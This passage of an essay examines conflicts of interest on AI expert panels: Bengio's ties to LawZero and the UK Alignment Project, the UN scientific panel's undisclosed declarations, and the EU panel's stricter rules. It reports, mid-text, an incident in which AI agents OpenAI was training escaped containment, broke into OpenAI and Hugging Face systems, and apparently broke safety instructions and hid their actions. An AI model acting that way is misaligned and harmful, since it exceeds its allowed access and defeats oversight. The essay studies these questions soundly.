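
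The notice records that officials had prepared a conflicts assessment, as procurement law requires, but not what they concluded. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that an assessment had taken place, and that it had confirmed this. The minister may be right about the law, but outsiders still have to take the organisers' word, as they did with the WHO's flu advisers in 2009.

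The second question concerns the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also hosts the report's secretariat, runs the project. It says the fund is worth more than £27 million and has backers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Bengio joined the project's expert advisory board in July 2025.

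By February 2026 the fund had chosen its first 60 projects, one of them led by Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to develop safer AI. The UK AI Security Institute publicly featured the project among three examples of its grants and named Bengio as LawZero's founder. The institute had received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed.

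In October 2026, Kahl reports, the government faced a further question in the House of Lords about how much LawZero had received, what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, and what the board's members had declared. The government answered that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The money goes to LawZero for staff and overheads, not to Bengio. The government did not mention declarations or recusals in its answer.

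Keeping the board out of the selection removes the most obvious conflict, since Bengio could not vote to fund his own research. Board members could still have influenced the fund's priorities, and an adviser who helps to set those can make them fit his own research without seeing an application. The UK government described the project as "guided by" the board when it launched it, and as "led by" the board in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Kahl notes that the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, so members could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand.

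The grant also links the report indirectly to the companies whose systems it assesses, because some of them back the fund that pays for part of LawZero's work. This link is weak, since LawZero's grant is under 3% of the fund, many other organisations contribute to the fund, and Bengio was warning about AI long before the grant. His stake in LawZero's research seems more important. A report that makes the dangers look serious and existing safeguards look inadequate could help LawZero raise money, even if every sentence in it is accurate. There is no evidence that this affected the text. The government could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing the board's declarations of interest and the date it first consulted each member.

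## The UN and EU scientific panels on AI and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) on cybersecurity. Some of the agents got past the limits meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

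New scientific panels at the United Nations and the European Union both responded to the incident. Bengio belongs to both and co-chairs the UN panel, which published a brief on the incident about two months after it became public. The EU panel held a special meeting and had questions for OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. The main difference between the panels is that the UN appointed several people who work for AI companies, while the EU bars them.

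### Forty seats and 2,600 applicants

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as the High-Level Advisory Body had proposed. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for candidates that autumn. The organisers judged candidates on their expertise, looked for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and considered governments' nominations. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed all of them to three-year terms in February 2026.

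About one applicant in 65 got a seat, so most of the choosing happened inside the UN after the call had closed. Governments made the formal appointments, but they received exactly as many names as there were seats. The WHO had given the public two weeks to comment on the proposed members of its origins panel, but the UN describes no such step in its account of the AI panel's selection.

The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining. Euronews (2026) reported that the United States opposed the panel as a whole. Ukraine objected to the ties of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at the state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission. The Assembly appointed him along with the other nominees.

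Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have objected to almost any Russian nominee, but its objection shows the limits of serving "in a personal capacity", as all 40 members do. Neznamov, like the others, has promised not to take instructions from any government. Outsiders can't easily check that promise when a state controls the member's employer, and the member may know what the employer wants without being told. The Chinese scientists who voted in Wuhan on the laboratory hypothesis were in a similar position.

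### Employers the public can see and declarations it can't

The panel's *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each member. Five work for large companies that build or sell AI: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Silvio Savarese at Salesforce, and Neznamov. A few others founded smaller firms, including Román Orús of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. People from companies make up a much smaller share of the panel than they did of the European expert group of 2018. The biographies of two members, Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song, list no employer.

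Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, but Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in it, and Google and Meta compete with it. It is hard to know which way such ties might bias a member. Lurie and colleagues found that on the FDA's committees, even ties to a drug maker's competitor were associated with more favourable votes.

The UN requires members to disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but it does not appear to have published any of the declarations. The members' page contains only biographies, and the panel's first report includes no declarations. The *FAQ* does not explain who reviews the declarations or when a member must step out of a discussion. Disclosure therefore works much as it did for the WHO's flu advisers in 2009, except that the panel members' names are public.

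A page of that first report shows why publication would help. In discussing open-source AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called Meta's Llama models "powerful" and mentioned models from Google and Sberbank. All three companies employ members of the panel. The panel also described Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as part of a "highly competitive" alternative. Another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business. For Sberbank's GigaChat, the panel cited a post on the bank's corporate blog.

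The passage may be fair. Any history of open models would mention Llama and Qwen, and the panel also listed models from India, Japan and elsewhere. But readers can't tell who drafted the page, or whether the members with a stake in these models recused themselves from discussing it. A sentence on recusals would have answered the second question.

The UN could have drawn on companies' knowledge without giving their employees a say over the whole report. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed a separate industry council through which large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI could advise the experts. It also proposed that each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry.

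### "Broad consensus" in four months

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They published their report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The deadline was political, because governments were to discuss the report in Geneva the following week.

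The panel says it has a mandate to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements". It wrote in the report's disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It then called the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had smoothed over the disagreements it was supposed to document. They slightly misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members disagreed with something. The actual wording allows for disagreement without showing whether there was any, which if anything supports their objection.

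The panel did document some disagreements. In a section on gaps in the evidence, it wrote that economic forecasts diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. This helps officials, who can track both to see which forecasters are proving right. The panel was less informative about catastrophic risk. In the executive summary, it warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it did not indicate there how many researchers, on or off the panel, hold that view.

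The mandate can fairly be read as concerning disagreements in science at large rather than those among the members. Even on that reading, the panel could have found out where scientists disagree with little effort by privately asking each of its 40 members, who come from 37 countries and many disciplines, a dozen questions. It could have published the spread of answers without names.

The panel may have lacked an agreed procedure for doing this. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles. They therefore adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states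 that decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Not having a plenary has advantages, because it gives governments less control over the panel. But it also leaves 40 newcomers to invent their own rules while writing a report against a deadline.

The governments agreed in the resolution to confine the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the report doesn't cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Baltimore also excluded military uses at Asilomar in 1975, but that was the organisers' own choice. The UN panel at least explained the restriction in its report.

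Bengio's other work raises a different problem. One of the UN panel's main points is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because they can either act before the evidence is good or wait for it and possibly act too late. The panel cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired, in support. The point is sensible and there is nothing wrong with the citation, but a minister who hears the same warning from both panels may count it as two independent judgements, when the UN panel relied partly on the earlier report and shared its chair.

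### A brief in two months

The first public accounts of the break-in appeared in July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from 21 July. The UN panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first of its shorter "thematic briefs", 62 days later, on 21 September. That is quick for 40 people spread over every continent, most of whom have other jobs, but slower than the American Academies, which answered questions about Covid-19 within days.

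The panel could move fast because it already existed and was free to choose the subjects of its briefs. The examples it gave in July included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of rules on AI, but not loss of control. However, it had also promised briefs on pressing issues "as they arise", and this issue emerged three weeks later.

The members relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, earlier research, and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's work provided a check on the companies' accounts, but the members did not investigate the incident themselves. The panel had no power to demand records from OpenAI, much as the WHO's origins panel could not obtain records from China.

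The UN released the text as an "advance unedited version", meaning it had not been through the UN's usual editing. It promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, which is good practice for a rapid panel because readers can see that the text may change. Whether other scientists had checked the findings matters more than the editing. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the accompanying press release, states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This protects the members from political editing but does not replace scientific review. Neither the press release nor the UN's page on the brief mentions outside reviewers, whereas the American Academies used them for even their shortest Covid-19 letters.

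One small sign of hurry is that the press release's quotation from Qinghua Lu, an Australian member who specialises in AI engineering, contains the same sentence twice.

The panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The default one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Bengio leaned towards the second. He said loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were now present together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

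These interpretations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If poor security was the main problem, OpenAI could fix much of it with ordinary engineering. If the training was at fault, better containment might fail against a more capable agent. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It rightly added that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of stronger systems, though the incident doesn't show that they will lose control either.

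The panel may not prescribe policy, so it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and recommended none of them. Public statements about the brief dropped this distinction the same day. Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and the UN's own news service presented the brief as a demand in the headline of its story, which Global Issues carried as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

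### Some experts and others

The brief says little about the worst outcomes. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the panel as writing that some experts find the marginalisation or extinction of humanity plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely". The panel added that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these outcomes are.

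This is clearer than the European expert group's 2019 footnote on superintelligence, but cruder than the three positions in the International AI Safety Report. It has no obvious place for people who think extinction is unlikely but still worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Many AI specialists may hold that view, judging by their median estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

The panel was right that no reliable estimate exists, but it could still have published its members' own estimates, labelled as opinions. A government would reasonably plan differently if 38 of the 40 members put the chance of extinction this century below 1% than if 20 of them put it above 10%. The panel could have written the same sentence about "some" experts and "others" in either case.

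In New York on the day of the brief, three members discussed the tone of the debate, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP. A reporter asked Barral about recent warnings, including one by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, that the people who build AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Barral replied that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people talked as if the danger were either killer robots or nothing much. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said they disagree about the extrapolations. He saw little use in raising one's voice, because "someone else can also shout very loudly".

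Barral's employer also builds AI agents and would probably benefit from a calmer public debate. That is a reason to publish the declaration of interests, but it is weak grounds for dismissing the remark. Bengio made a similar point, although his research programme and public positions would, if anything, incline him towards the opposite view.

These comments weren't minority statements. Barral was answering a question about other people's warnings, and the story does not report any member criticising the brief. It is unclear whether all 40 members agreed with the press release issued the same day, in which the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

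### The critics and their own ties

The most detailed criticism of the panel's independence comes from a July 2026 article by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had belonged to the High-Level Advisory Body, which recommended creating the panel, and the article disclosed her role. She might want the panel to succeed, or might have preferred a different design.

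In that article, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had named its four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not disclosed the amounts or any conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish every member's declaration, set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and explain how it decides when members disagree. They also asked governments to pool their contributions so that no single country would pay for a particular text. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, noted below it that it had also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

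Tucker and colleagues thought the July report gave too much prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced AI systems, and that its emphases matched the research of some prominent members. The executive summary only partly supports this criticism. Its discussion of risks begins with AI-generated sexual abuse material, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health, and covers catastrophic risks later. Only some of the report's seven domains concern advanced AI or security; others cover the economy, human rights and children. But the central warning on the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Without an account of how the members chose and ranked their topics, nobody can tell how much their own research influenced the choice.

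They also noticed that the panel used a lot of evidence from developers or people close to them, despite warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems. This problem is hard to avoid because few outsiders can test the most advanced models before release, but the panel could have labelled the findings that depended on such evidence.

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Petter Ericson criticized the brief and objected to the choice of this incident, and of AI agents, as the first case. In their view, OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and failed to enforce the rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They saw the incident as a familiar failure of security and corporate conduct, for which liability law already offers a remedy. They argued that the panel had shifted the blame from the company to its software by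 focusing on the model's goals.

The panel had anticipated some of this, explaining in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that the behaviour followed from corporate choices about training, testing and access. Tucker and colleagues quote that passage but point to others that go further, including one in which the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. They are right that this attributes a motive. But their own claim that such systems categorically lack intentions is also stronger than the argument requires, because a company can be liable for a dangerous product whether or not the product has goals.

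Liability and research on training also compete less directly than the critics suggest. A court can make OpenAI pay for the damage, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but it still has to know what to change. The panel discussed liability, along with difficulties such as proving causation and losses too large for one firm to cover. Its mandate prevented it from recommending the liability rules the critics wanted, but it could have given the subject more space.

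Another critic, Salvaggio, connected the emphasis to co-chair Bengio. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio argued that the July report's definition of AI reflected Bengio's concern with existential risk, and that warnings about that risk "function as free advertising" for the industry. If so, worried scientists on a panel could help AI companies as much as the companies' own employees could. But this argument is hard to test because it treats both praise and alarm as good for business. The members also elected a co-chair, Ressa, whose journalism dealt with disinformation on social media platforms, so Bengio's interests were not the only ones represented in the panel's leadership.

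### Donors and "conflicts"

Four days after the brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

This admission was awkward for a panel that calls itself independent. It doesn't show that money affected the brief, which was critical of OpenAI. Its significance depends on which members had the ties, how much money they or their institutions received, and whether anyone stepped aside, all of which belong in a public declaration. It also matters whether a donor had bought shares in the companies or made a charitable grant. A shareholder gains when the company's value rises, while a philanthropist may have given money out of concern about what the company was building.

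Bengio's relevant ties include LawZero and the British roles that Kahl has questioned. The brief could help LawZero much as the International AI Safety Report could.

The panel defends its independence mostly by describing safeguards against outside instructions. As UN "experts on mission", members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat provides support but does not direct the scientific work. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

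These arrangements offer fairly convincing protection from governments and UN officials. Tucker and colleagues had asked in July whether states could filter the panel's texts, as they do with the climate panel's summaries for policymakers. The UN says nobody there reviews or approves the findings. The secretariat's independence is less clear. Oweke wrote that member states had been unwilling to give the secretariat role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet that office now coordinates the secretariat. The rapporteurs for the July report also came from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which have their own programmes on AI.

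Against members' own interests, the panel relies on personal capacity and on disclosure to the UN. Neither gives the public a way to check.

### The European panel

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the EU's scientific panel on AI in June 2026. The panel helps the Commission enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic develop. Its advice can therefore contribute to action against a particular company, which is a good reason for its rules on members' interests to be stricter than the UN panel's.

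Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or hold certain kinds of contract with one. The AI Act also forbids them to take instructions from anyone and requires each of them to make a public declaration of interests, so outsiders can check a member's ties without relying on journalists to uncover them.

The EU panel's rules on decisions and dissent are in Regulation 2025/454, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, about 15 months before it appointed the members. That order was sensible because people find it easier to agree on how to treat a minority before they know who will be in it. The UN panel had members before it had such rules, and its founding resolution did not settle how to write them.

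The European panel can also seek evidence in a way that the UN panel cannot. Under the AI Act, it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and it can formally alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission decides how to respond, and the panel cannot compel a company itself.

The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October, 80 days after the OECD's entry on the incident and 18 days after the UN's brief. It had questions for both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents of its own. Questions are less immediately useful to governments than a finished text, but they may bring out facts that neither company had chosen to publish. The UN panel's brief could only be as complete as the accounts it drew on.

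| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Who appoints them | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 | The European Commission |
| People employed by AI companies | Allowed; at least five are members | Barred, along with people who hold certain contracts |
| Declarations of interest | Required by the UN, apparently unpublished | Required and public |
| Rules on disagreement | None in the founding resolution; the July report claims a "broad consensus" | Set out in Regulation 2025/454 before the members were chosen |
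| Evidence from companies | Whatever they or independent investigators publish | The panel can ask the Commission to request more |
| Response to the incident | A public brief on 21 September | A special meeting on 9 October and questions to two companies |

The European design handles conflicts of interest and evidence better, but it has drawbacks. A panel without company employees has fewer people who know how a large laboratory trains and tests its agents day to day. It can still question such people as witnesses, as the American biosecurity board did with the flu researchers, provided it hears from more than one side. The Commission also has an institutional conflict of interest. It appoints the experts, receives their alerts and enforces the law they advise on, so it might prefer members who support vigorous enforcement, or members who are unlikely to embarrass it by demanding more enforcement.

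The European bar on company employees would remove at least five of the UN panel's 40 members, and perhaps some of those who founded smaller firms. That would leave about 35 people, enough for a scientific panel, though the General Assembly would have to find replacements from the same countries or regions to keep the panel balanced. The bar would not have changed who was co-chair, since Bengio also sits on the European panel and his role at LawZero evidently did not disqualify him. A rule about company money covers Barral's salary but not a scientist's intellectual commitments, and it may not cover philanthropic money of the kind Byline Times investigated.
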